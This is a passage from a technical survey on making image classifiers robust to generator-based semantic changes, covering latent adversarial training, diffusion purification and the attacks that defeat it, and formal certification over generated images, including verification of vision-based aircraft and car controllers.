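Gowal and colleagues compare AdvMix with RandMix, which draws the fine styles at random instead of searching for them. The difference is clearest on coloured MNIST digits. In the training data, each digit tended to have its own colour, so a classifier could learn the colour instead of the shape. In the test data, the colours were random. With a linear classifier and only red, green and blue digits, RandMix reached 88.6% accuracy when the generator's training data had balanced colours, 83.2% when 99% of those digits were red, and 53.6% when 99.9% were red. AdvMix stayed at 85% in all three cases.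 The search can find colours that the generator rarely produces and that random draws therefore hardly ever include. When the colours were balanced, AdvMix did slightly worse than RandMix, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to unstable adversarial training.

On CelebA faces, AdvMix raised a smile detector's accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3%, which removed 21% of its errors. RandMix reached 90.4%. AdvMix also gained between one and two points on three other attributes, whose names are withheld in the paper as sensitive. Training against pixel changes mostly lowered accuracy, though the smile detector improved to 91.1% with a limit of 4/255.

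All these figures are for ordinary test images. They fit the finding of Stutz and colleagues that training on the manifold reduces test error, and they are good evidence that AdvMix weakens reliance on misleading colours. They don't measure how well the classifier withstands any attack, including one on the fine styles.

### Training and testing on the same learned set

Wong and Kolter did measure accuracy under attack, using CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with their learned set of blurs, weather and digital damage. In the table below, the known corruptions are the 12 kinds the generator learned from, and the new ones are three kinds that no training image contained. The worst-case columns give accuracy after PGD searches the latent codes within a radius of 2.7 or 10.2. A quarter of the real corruptions lie within the smaller radius and three quarters within the larger.

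| Training | Ordinary images | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case, 2.7 | Worst case, 10.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| Pixel attacks ($\ell_\infty$) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 23.6% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 17.8% |
| Random members of the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 43.4% |
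| Worst members of the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 55.6% |

At the larger radius, adversarial training kept 55.6% accuracy, versus 17.8% for training on the corrupted images. Training on random members of the learned set accounts for about two thirds of this improvement, and the adversarial search adds the remaining 12 points. (The paper's text compares 17.8% with 66%, but the 66% is for a radius of 3.9, where training on corrupted images kept 37.2%.)

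Those 12 points need careful interpretation because the training and the worst-case test use the same learned set. For fog, both use the generator's version of it. A classifier trained on real corrupted images is at a disadvantage in the worst-case columns because its training data included none of the generator's outputs.

The columns for known and new corruptions avoid this problem because the generator did not make those test images. On those images, training with the learned set still beat training on the corrupted images directly by 3 to 5 points. But random sampling did just as well as the search, so the benefit came from the variety of the generated images. The new corruptions were also similar to the known ones, adding one more kind each of blur, weather and digital damage.

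Training against pixel changes protected better in the worst case than training on real corrupted images at both radii. Some robustness therefore transferred from pixel changes to the learned set, although much less at radius 10.2 than at 2.7.

In the material-naming task under changed lighting, adversarial training on the learned set reached 35.4% worst-case accuracy at the full radius, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs under all their lighting conditions. When tested on real photographs under varied lighting, adversarial training reached 41.7% and training on the real photographs reached 45.2%. A developer who expects only ordinary changes of light would do better with the real photographs. At the full radius, the search could hide objects in shadow, so some of the worst-case images may have no recoverable answer.

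### Robustness beyond the generator

Robey and colleagues use three training algorithms. The first follows gradients to find a harmful input code for the generator, the second draws several random codes and keeps the worst, and the third trains on all the random draws. They test on images that their generators did not make. On parts of ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test photographs with added snow, frost, contrast changes and similar corruptions, they report gains of up to 30 points over other training methods.

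They also chained two generators to prepare a classifier for two simultaneous changes, and applied generators trained on one dataset to other datasets. Both worked, so the robustness extended to new images and combinations, though each kind of change was one a generator had learned. The later *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* limits its aim in the same way, so that a generator of lighting changes gives robustness to lighting. A developer still has to collect examples of each condition that matters, and a poor snow generator may prepare the classifier for unrealistic snow.

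Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, looked for protection against kinds of change that nobody had trained for. They took 76,680 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes and trained a StyleGAN on the training portion. They then replaced every photograph with the closest image that the StyleGAN could make. For this artificial dataset, the exact manifold is known. Their method, DMAT, adds two worst-case losses for each image $g(w)$:

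$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<4/255}L\big(f(g(w)+\delta),y\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<0.02}L\big(f(g(w+\lambda)),y\big).$$

The left-hand search adds pixel noise, and the right-hand one changes the latent code. Against these two attacks, DMAT kept almost all of ordinary adversarial training's pixel robustness and most of latent training's latent robustness. The ImageNet results that Xiao and colleagues reported two years later are almost identical to Lin's, so they probably come from the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

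The next table gives accuracy under attacks that were not used to train any of the networks. Fog, snow and the other attacks are adversarial versions that search for a pattern of that kind that causes errors.

| Attack | Pixel training | Latent training | DMAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 73.3% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Fog | 19.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| Snow | 46.4% | 28.4% | 51.2% |
| Elastic distortion | 50.3% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
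| Gabor noise (striped texture) | 50.4% | 5.2% | 51.6% |
| JPEG artefacts | 10.2% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
| $\ell_2$ pixel noise | 42.0% | 5.9% | 51.4% |

Latent training alone did worse than pixel training against every one of these attacks except fog. Combining the two did best against all of them, but the combined model was also almost five points more accurate on unattacked images, which could explain the gains for snow and JPEG artefacts and most of the gain for elastic distortion. The gains of 12 points for fog and 9 for $\ell_2$ noise are too large to explain this way. Both remained when Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different adversarial training loss, but the gain for snow disappeared.

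The team then tested the same networks on the original photographs, which lie off the StyleGAN's manifold. DMAT again beat pixel training, by 13 points against fog and 9 against $\ell_2$ noise. This is the best evidence in these studies that a latent search can help against changes the generator does not produce. But DMAT trains on two adversarial images per photograph instead of one, and a control with two pixel attacks would show how much of the gain comes from the extra examples.

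Poursaeed and colleagues report broader protection from training on images found by searching StyleGAN's inputs, without using any pixel attacks. They change the styles and noise inputs a few layers at a time, then mix the resulting images with an equal number of clean ones. To keep out unrealistic images, they use only those that fooled the classifier within ten steps. The table gives accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of scene. "Perceptual" attacks limit how much an image can change, using a learned measure of visual difference.

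| Training | Ordinary images | PGD | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StyleGAN search | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Perceptual attacks | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

The paper reports average accuracy on unseen attacks of 42.1% for the StyleGAN search and 36.5% for perceptual training, but the two averages cover different attacks. On the three attacks that neither network had trained against, the averages are 46.5% and 43.0%. The StyleGAN search has a larger advantage on ordinary images, where its accuracy is 17 points higher than that of perceptual training and slightly above the 88.9% from standard training.

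The 39.4% accuracy under PGD is hard to reconcile with Lin's results, where latent training left less than 1%. Unlike Lin's, Poursaeed's search also changes StyleGAN's noise inputs, so the training images may have contained something close to pixel noise, which could explain the higher accuracy. A weaker PGD test would produce the same gap, and an independent run with a standard attack such as AutoAttack would help decide between the two explanations.

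Poursaeed and colleagues also criticise AdvMix for searching only the fine styles, and argue that coarse changes don't alter labels such as gender. But their attack sometimes made women's faces more masculine, so Gowal's caution seems justified for gender classification. For bedrooms and kitchens, coarse changes are probably safe. The benefit on other real data was small. A classifier of cats and cars, trained on images from another collection, improved from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs.

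### Diffusion models as training material

Generative models have been most successful in robust training as a source of extra training images, not of perturbations. The developer trains a diffusion model on the ordinary training images, uses it to generate millions of new labelled ones, and runs standard adversarial training on the enlarged dataset. The attack in the inner loop is still PGD within a small pixel limit. The extra data helps because adversarial training overfits badly. Robustness on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving.

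Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 8/255. A network trained without synthetic images kept 55.3% accuracy. A network of similar size kept 63.4% with one million synthetic images and 67.3% with 20 million, though training also ran longer as the data grew.

Their addition is to use the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. While removing noise, a diffusion model computes feature vectors that turn out to be useful for recognising objects. The new loss rewards a classifier when its features for an attacked image $x'$ point in the same direction as the diffusion model's features for a lightly noised copy $x_t$ of the original:

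$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\big(P(h(x')),\,h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the ordinary adversarial training loss, $h$ gives the classifier's features, and $P$ is a small trainable network that converts them to the diffusion model's format. The diffusion model stays frozen and is needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

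In the February 2026 results, this raised accuracy under attack from 55.3% to 57.7% without synthetic images, but only from 67.3% to 67.9% with 20 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255 and four million synthetic images, accuracy under attack rose from 54.3% to 56.4% for one network and from 54.9% to 55.5% for another. Both networks also gained about two percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 72.0% accuracy under attack and 95.1% without an attack.

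To test whether any network trained on noisy images would work as well as a diffusion model, Huang and colleagues trained the same architecture to classify noisy images and used its features as the target. Accuracy under attack was 62.6%, compared with 64.1% for the diffusion features and 63.4% for no target, so learning to generate images seems to matter. The gains also carried over from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$ noise, where they were four to five points on ImageNet. But every attack in these comparisons is a pixel attack, so the figures don't measure how the classifiers would cope with a change of pose or weather.

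### Purification

Purification also uses a diffusion model, but at test time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an incoming image by running the forward process up to some step $t$, then denoises the noisy image $x_t$. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither network needs retraining, and the defence doesn't assume any particular attack.

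The main choice is how much noise to add. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the image's content. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes a tenth of the way through the noise schedule, which leaves $\bar\alpha_t\approx0.90$ under the DDPM schedule. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the added noise then has a typical size of 0.32, about five times the 0.063 that an attack with a limit of 8/255 can add.

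Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. One proves that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images come steadily closer as the noise grows. The other bounds how far the purified image can be from the clean one:

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\,C_1+\gamma\,C_2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on the amount of noise. The bound is smallest with no noise and no purification, so it accounts only for the harm of adding noise. The case for a benefit from noise depends on the first theorem, which does not establish how close the distributions are at the noise level DiffPure uses.

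In initial tests, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. It also did well against attacks that were not used in adversarial training. In a separate test where the attack bent the image slightly, a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise kept 4.8% accuracy, while Nie and colleagues report 55.0% for DiffPure.

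Much of this depends on randomness. When the denoising was deterministic, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 39.9%. An attacker can average the gradient over many random runs. Nie's tests averaged over 20, but a later attack was more effective. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 46.8% accuracy for DiffPure under PGD with averaged gradients. The adversarially trained network that had scored 65.2% under AutoAttack scored 68.9% in the same test. According to Huang and colleagues, this is why RobustBench, the standard ranking of robust classifiers, leaves out defences that rely on randomness at test time.

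### Why generated images survive purification

With DiffPure, the classifier kept 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in Dai's tests, but only 21.6% on AdvDiff's steered images. With three other diffusion purifiers, it kept between 23% and 27% on the steered images. With DiffPure, it correctly classified 95.4% of the images that the same generator made without steering, so a general problem with synthetic images can't explain the drop.

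The reason becomes clearer if we imagine a perfect denoiser. Given the noisy image $x_t$, it would draw a purified image $\hat x$ from

$$p(\hat x\mid x_t)\propto p(\hat x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

The factor $p(\hat x)$ favours realistic images, and the exponential favours images close to the one that came in. Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ to $x+\delta$. On average, the exponential favours the attacked image over the clean one by a factor whose logarithm is

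$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t\|\delta\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}.$$

If an attack changes all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, then at DiffPure's noise level, the denoiser must assign the clean image a natural log-probability at least about 53 higher than the attacked image's to recover it. This makes the clean image only about 1.7% more likely per pixel value, which is easily possible because adversarial noise is unlike anything in real photographs.

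An image from a similar generator removes this advantage. Its $p(\hat x)$ is already high, so this term doesn't push the denoiser towards another image, and the exponential favours the input. A larger change makes the exponential favour the input more strongly, because the logarithm grows with $\|\delta\|^2$. Nie and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that DiffPure can't defend against colour changes.

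A purifier with denoising steps similar to the generator's later ones will probably leave AdvDiff's adversarial patterns in place, even though the images often look almost the same as unsteered ones. Any pattern in the finished image has already survived those later steps. Dai and colleagues give much the same explanation, noting that the CIFAR-10 attack and the purifiers use the same diffusion model.

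On ImageNet, DiffPure kept 59.2% accuracy against DiffAttack, which edits real photographs by shallow inversion. This was only nine points below its accuracy on clean photographs. DiffPure kept 24.8% accuracy against the untargeted version of AdvDiff, which had a 75.2% success rate. Dai and colleagues suggest that DiffAttack's edits are closer to pixel perturbations.

### Blurring before purification

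Dai and colleagues propose a defence that destroys fine detail without checking whether it is plausible. On ImageNet, it replaces each pixel with the average of the other pixels in a surrounding three-by-five window. A diffusion model trained for super-resolution (making a sharp image from a poor one) then restores the detail in 15 steps. The restoration needs no gradient guidance, and the method takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 13.3 for DiffPure.

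| Images | DiffPure | Blur and restore | With fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 71.0% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, AdvDiff | 21.6% | 34.0% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet, AdvDiff | 24.8% | 42.2% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet, DiffAttack | 59.2% | 65.5% | 66.4% |

Fine-tuning here means training the restoration model further on blurred images from the target dataset, including attacked ones. The improvement against AdvDiff suggests part of that attack's effect lies in fine detail, which the blur removes even when it matches what a diffusion model would generate. With the defence, the classifier still mislabels well over half of the AdvDiff images. Some of these may no longer show the class AdvDiff was meant to generate, in which case a purifier should not restore that label. A blur over a few pixels would also leave changes of pose, weather or background intact.

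The results against an attacker who knows about the defence are less convincing. Dai and colleagues report 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with averaged gradients, but the attack uses only the diffusion model's gradients because their blur code blocks its own, which they present as a strength. The blur just averages neighbouring pixels, a simple linear operation, so an attacker could easily write a version that lets gradients through. Until someone runs that attack, the 80.9% measures resistance only to attackers who don't use the blur's gradients.

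## Proving robustness over a generator's outputs

A search of a generated set can find errors, but only a certificate can establish that there are none. To get one, researchers join the generator $g$ to the classifier $f$ and analyse the combined network over a region $Z$ of latent codes. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they try to prove that

$$f(g(z,x))=y\quad\text{for every }z\in Z.$$

The region can be as simple as a line segment or a small ball, which existing verification tools accept.

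### Why the bounds become loose

Many of these networks alternate linear layers with ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. A linear layer maps a line segment to another line segment, but a ReLU bends the segment wherever a neuron's value crosses zero. After many layers, a short segment in latent space can become a path with thousands of bends in pixel space. Tracking every straight piece of that path exactly can exhaust a computer's memory.

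Verifiers usually save work by enclosing the path in a simpler shape. Interval arithmetic uses a box, which records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Suppose two neurons both equal $z$, with $z$ between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but the box doesn't record that they are equal, so it allows any difference from $-1$ to $1$. Later layers amplify this error, and the final bounds may allow every possible answer.

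More precise convex shapes have a different problem. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. If it includes a face turned left and the same face turned right, it also includes their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a double exposure. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, point out that any convex method must account for such images, even though the generator never produces them. They tried two precise convex methods on 100 latent lines for MNIST, and neither could prove anything useful.

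### ApproxLine

Their own method, ApproxLine, follows the line exactly where it can and uses boxes where there are too many pieces. At each ReLU, it splits the segments that bend. Before a convolutional layer, it replaces each run of short neighbouring segments with one box. Long segments stay exact because a box around them would include too much empty space.

In the paper's small example, a path through two neurons has corners at $(1,2)$, $(-1,3)$, $(-1,3.5)$, $(1,4.5)$ and $(3.5,2)$. Its four segments correspond to 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the latent line. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which splits two of the segments and leaves six. ApproxLine puts the first five in a box that runs from 0 to 1 for one neuron and from 2 to 4.5 for the other. The box represents 60% of the latent line, and the remaining segment represents the other 40%. After the last layer, every point in the box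 gives the desired answer but part of the segment does not, so at least 60% of the codes on the line are safe.

In general, let piece $A_j$ represent a share $\lambda_j$ of the line, and let $D$ be the set of outputs with the desired answer. Then

$$\sum_{A_j\subseteq D}\lambda_j\;\le\;\Pr[\text{desired answer}]\;\le\;\sum_{A_j\cap D\ne\varnothing}\lambda_j.$$

If every piece lies inside $D$, the certificate covers the whole line. Otherwise ApproxLine gives guaranteed bounds on the share of the line that is safe, and it can tighten them by measuring how much of each remaining segment lies in $D$.

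Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces, using a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a detector of 40 facial attributes with 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine computed upper and lower bounds that differed by less than 0.002 on average, in under 30 seconds. Exact tracking often ran out of memory. Random sampling often failed to reach an equally narrow interval within a minute, but the comparison treats a timeout as if sampling had produced no information, when a wider interval would still have been useful.

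The team also encoded one photograph and its mirror image and followed the line between the two codes, along which the head appears to turn. They proved that the detector's answer stayed the same along the whole line for 32 of the 40 attributes. When they added a moustache to a face, the answers for 30 attributes stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The answer for "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line, though a person might reasonably change that answer as a moustache appears. The proofs compare the detector's answers with its answer at the start of the line, so they show that the answers are consistent but not that they are correct.

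### GCert

Interpolating between two latent codes may change more than the tester intended. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) note in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* that interpolating between faces turned in different directions can also change their apparent gender. Their system, GCert, prepares the generator so that a straight step in latent space changes one property gradually.

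To separate the properties, GCert computes the Jacobian $J(z)$, a matrix whose entries measure how much each pixel changes with each latent number. It splits $J^\top J$ into a low-rank part and noise, then extracts perpendicular directions from the low-rank part. Each direction should correspond to one kind of change, such as opening the eyes. For high-resolution faces, this gives about 35 directions.

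To make the changes gradual, GCert retrains the generator with an extra loss. It picks two codes $z_0$ and $z_1$ and a point $z_\lambda$ a fraction $\lambda$ of the way between them, and penalises

$$\big\|g(z_\lambda)-(1-\lambda)\,g(z_0)-\lambda\,g(z_1)\big\|.$$

(The paper prints one term with the opposite sign, but only this version fits its explanation.) As a side effect, this loss favours intermediate images that resemble a pixel blend of the two ends, which for a turning head is the double exposure that causes problems for convex methods. The ordinary training loss counteracts this by favouring realistic images. In 10,000 checks on shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared objects, the intermediate images always stayed within the range set by the two ends, so combining the two losses seems to work for simple changes.

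Yuan and colleagues call their certification complete, meaning that it fails only if the classifier's prediction changes somewhere on the segment. This holds for the generated images. They also argue that the segment contains exactly the intended images, for example every rotation up to 30 degrees and nothing else. This argument is weaker because a continuous path can still pass through unintended images, and directions computed at the starting code may mix several properties further along.

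On MNIST, GCert found how far it could rotate each of 100 digits before the classifier's prediction changed. The average was 41.1 degrees for a network with three fully connected layers and 52.9 when convolutional layers replaced two of them. A six-layer network reached 72.3 degrees, or 90.0 if its training data included rotated and shifted digits. An average of exactly 90.0 probably means the search went no further than 90 degrees. Each certification took one to four seconds.

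A face recognition network decides whether two photographs show the same person. GCert bounded the share of edited images for which this decision stayed the same. The share was between 97.6% and 100% for turning the head, but only between 60.3% and 69.7% for closing the eyes or adding glasses. On 500 larger images from a car's camera, Yuan and colleagues used a faster method with looser bounds. It certified the steering decision for 97.5% of images in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain, and for 96.2% in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. Some of the failures to certify may come from the loose bounds rather than the network.

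GCert also gave pixel ranges about 40% narrower than those of DeepG, an earlier tool that uses formulas to enclose all true rotations or shifts. Some of this difference may come from missed rotations rather than greater precision, because GCert's ranges include only the rotations its generator can make.

### Certifying a ball of codes

ApproxLine and GCert certify one line at a time. A classifier could be certified along both the "more fog" line and the "more blur" line and still fail on a mixture of fog and blur. Wu and colleagues certify a small ball around the centre of a CVAE's prior, which includes such mixtures. They train their generators the same way Wong and Kolter do.

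These generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. Verification tools work best with straight lines, so Wu and colleagues start by enclosing each sigmoid between two lines. If the tool proves the property with this enclosure, the proof also holds for the real network. If it finds a counterexample, they run the real network on that input. If the real network satisfies the property there, the counterexample came from the gap between the lines and the curve. They then exclude it by adding a bound made of two line segments that touch the curve at that point, and try again.

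With one pair of networks, this refinement increased the average certified radius for fog on CIFAR-10 from 0.273 to 0.287 and the average running time from 34 to 141 seconds. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images were certified, with the average time in brackets. Each attempt could take up to 20 minutes.

| Dataset | Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
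| MNIST | Brightness | 99 (3 s) | 96 (5 s) | 89 (14 s) |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 (8 s) | 84 (31 s) | 3 (123 s) |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 (21 s) | 4 (103 s) | 0 (136 s) |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 (39 s) | 11 (80 s) | 1 (178 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 (3 s) | 99 (3 s) | 94 (11 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 (34 s) | 64 (69 s) | 11 (256 s) |

These radii are small. They are in units of the prior's standard deviation, and even with a single latent dimension, only 8% of draws from the prior fall within 0.1 of the mean and 38% within 0.5. These shares fall as the number of dimensions grows. The ball is centred on the generator's average version of the changed image, so the certificate does not necessarily cover the original photograph.

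Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often their robustness can be proved. Wu and colleagues trained several MNIST classifiers and tested them on sheared digits from the generator. Adversarial training on pixels gave 79.5% accuracy, and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work across several training environments, gave 78.7%. At a radius of 0.1, the team could certify 73.8% of digits for the pixel-trained network but only 37.0% for the other. A network trained on generated shears did best on both measures, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% certified. Each proof rules out only one chosen wrong answer for an image, which is easier than ruling out all of them.

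### Smoothing over latent codes

The methods above have to track individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues could not apply theirs to networks as large as a ResNet. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. Wong and Kolter move it from pixels to latent codes. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a code many times, generates an image from each noisy code and returns the most common label. If that label has probability $p>\tfrac12$, the answer is the same for every code within

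$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The reason is that moving the code by a distance $R$ lowers the label's probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma)$, which is one half at the limit. With $\sigma=1$, a probability of 0.99 certifies a radius of 2.33, and a probability of 0.6 only 0.25.

Wong and Kolter used this method to train certifiably robust models for their CIFAR-10 corruptions and their lighting changes. However, certifying large radii requires a lot of noise. The classifier estimates $p$ by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 100,000 samples give the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. Certifying a radius of 10.2, which contains three quarters of the encoded corruptions, therefore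 requires a $\sigma$ of at least 2.7. Ordinary codes have a standard deviation of 1 in the same units, so the noise would often push codes outside the region where the decoder learned to make sensible images.

Such a classifier is also harder to use on a changed image than one that adds pixel noise. With pixel noise, if an attacker adds $\delta$ to $x$ and the defender adds $\eta$, the result is $x+\delta+\eta$, as the theorem requires. If the attacker instead makes a foggy image $g(z,x)$ and the defender runs the generator on that image with noise $\eta$, the result is usually not $g(z+\eta,x)$, the form the theorem requires here. To compute that form, a system that sees only the foggy image would first have to recover both the original $x$ and the code $z$.

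Zhang and colleagues applied the same latent certificate to their attribute-based classifiers. They added a second certificate for named attributes, which flips each attribute at random and certifies how many flips can be made without changing the smoothed answer.

### A GAN in place of a camera

A single correct label is often less important than what a machine does over time. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers an aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. From a tiny greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, the network estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$. The steering angle is then

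$$\phi=-0.74\,p-0.44\,\theta.$$

Nobody can list all the images that the camera might record at a given position. The team therefore trained a conditional GAN to generate them from $p$, $\theta$ and two latent numbers, which represent variation such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the GAN to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128.

The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering angles over every position, heading and latent code. The equations of motion then determine which cells the aircraft could reach next:

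$$p\leftarrow p+v\,\Delta t\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\tan\phi,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time step and $L$ the distance between the front and back wheels. Repeating this step gives a set that contains every possible path.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, probably because the aircraft would leave the runway before it could turn.

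The choice of generator affected what the proof could cover. Verification required a small, simple network, so the team trained one to copy a larger GAN. When they trained a small network adversarially instead, it produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof using it would not have covered the controller's behaviour when a dash was in view. The team also cut the latent range from $\pm1$ to $\pm0.8$ because images near its ends were distorted, and the proof covers only the narrower range.

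Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tightened this method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The original analysis rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. In their second case, a car brakes for a stopped vehicle and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a slow car moves much less than the 0.6-metre length of a cell. Rounding still adds a neighbouring cell, and after enough steps even a distant car that is almost stationary seems able to crash. For a convolutional controller, one-step analysis proved none of 10,000 cells safe. By treating three steps as one large network, Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

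For the aircraft, analysing two steps at a time shrank the final region from 661 cells to 240. The braking proof covers a variation of only 0.01 either way in each of its four latent numbers, which probably allows little change in the road or the vehicle ahead.

### From generated images to real ones

Each of these certificates covers one generator and one region of its codes. It does not cover real images that the generator cannot make from those codes, just as the pixel certificates did not cover Song's GAN images.

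Katz and colleagues measured this gap as the Euclidean distance from each training image to the closest generated image, where a distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from white to black. Their chosen generator came closer than the one that missed the dashes, but the proof does not use these distances. The "real" images came from a flight simulator, on one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the distances do not include the further gap between the simulator and an actual camera.

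A proof could include the gap by allowing some pixel noise around every generated image:

$$f(g(z,x)+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }z\in Z\text{ and }\|\delta\|\le d.$$

If every real image is within $d$ of a generated one, the certificate covers the real images too. Katz and colleagues suggest that future work combine generated changes with noise. With current generators, the gap between real and generated images may be too large for this. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Wong and Kolter's closest-member error on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ distance of about 3.9, nearly eight times the usual attack limit of 0.5. The gap for images nobody has collected is also unknown.

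More faithful generators would reduce $d$. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the GAN with a world model, a learned simulator of what the camera sees, whose latent variables have physical meanings. The world model reproduces unseen frames more accurately than GANs that have up to 130 times as many parameters. The paper also improves the verification procedure. With a GAN, the new procedure settled every state in a braking benchmark, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left open. With the world model, it settled over 80% of the states in a colour version of the benchmark.

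When latent variables have physical meaning, the tester knows which values can occur. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that verifiers otherwise have to use wide ranges, which cover many images the system would never see. Scale and realism remain obstacles. The method in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still requires small greyscale images and few latent variables. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) builds scenes from geometric rules instead of a generator, but still needs separate guarantees that its results carry over from simulation to the real world.

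Diffusion models produce better images, but they are much harder to verify neuron by neuron. The generators in the proofs above make an image in one pass, while a 50-step diffusion model runs a large network 50 times. Cai and colleagues found it impractical to join more than three steps of their much smaller braking system. Smoothing avoids this problem because it only needs samples. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses smoothing, apparently with conditional flow matching, a relative of diffusion that also turns noise into an image gradually. But at one second per image, generating the 100,000 samples in the earlier example would take about 28 hours for a single certificate.

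## Targets other than image classifiers

An image classifier gives one answer for each picture, so a tester has one label to preserve and one way to count an error. Many systems return something larger, such as a map, a label for every pixel or a translated sentence. Let $T(x)$ be the correct output for an input $x$, and let $D$ measure how far another output is from it. A changed input $x'$ is then an adversarial example if

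$$D\big(f(x'),T(x')\big)>\theta.$$

For a classifier, $D$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For other systems, someone has to choose $D$ and the threshold $\theta$, and their choice can make the same attack look weak or strong. The tester also has to know the correct output $T(x')$, usually by allowing only changes that don't alter it. This is harder when the output gives the position of every line on a road.

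### Hiding the edge of a road

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* presents MIRAGE, a May 2026 attack on MapTR, a network that maps the road around a car. MapTR converts pictures from six cameras into a set of lines seen from above. Each line has a type (lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing) and a confidence score. MIRAGE is designed either to hide real boundaries, so that a route planner may steer off the road, or to add false ones, so that the car stops or swerves.

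For each camera, MIRAGE encodes the real picture as a latent array $z_0$, adds a change $\delta$ of at most 0.5 per entry, and then adds noise:

$$z_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(z_0+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

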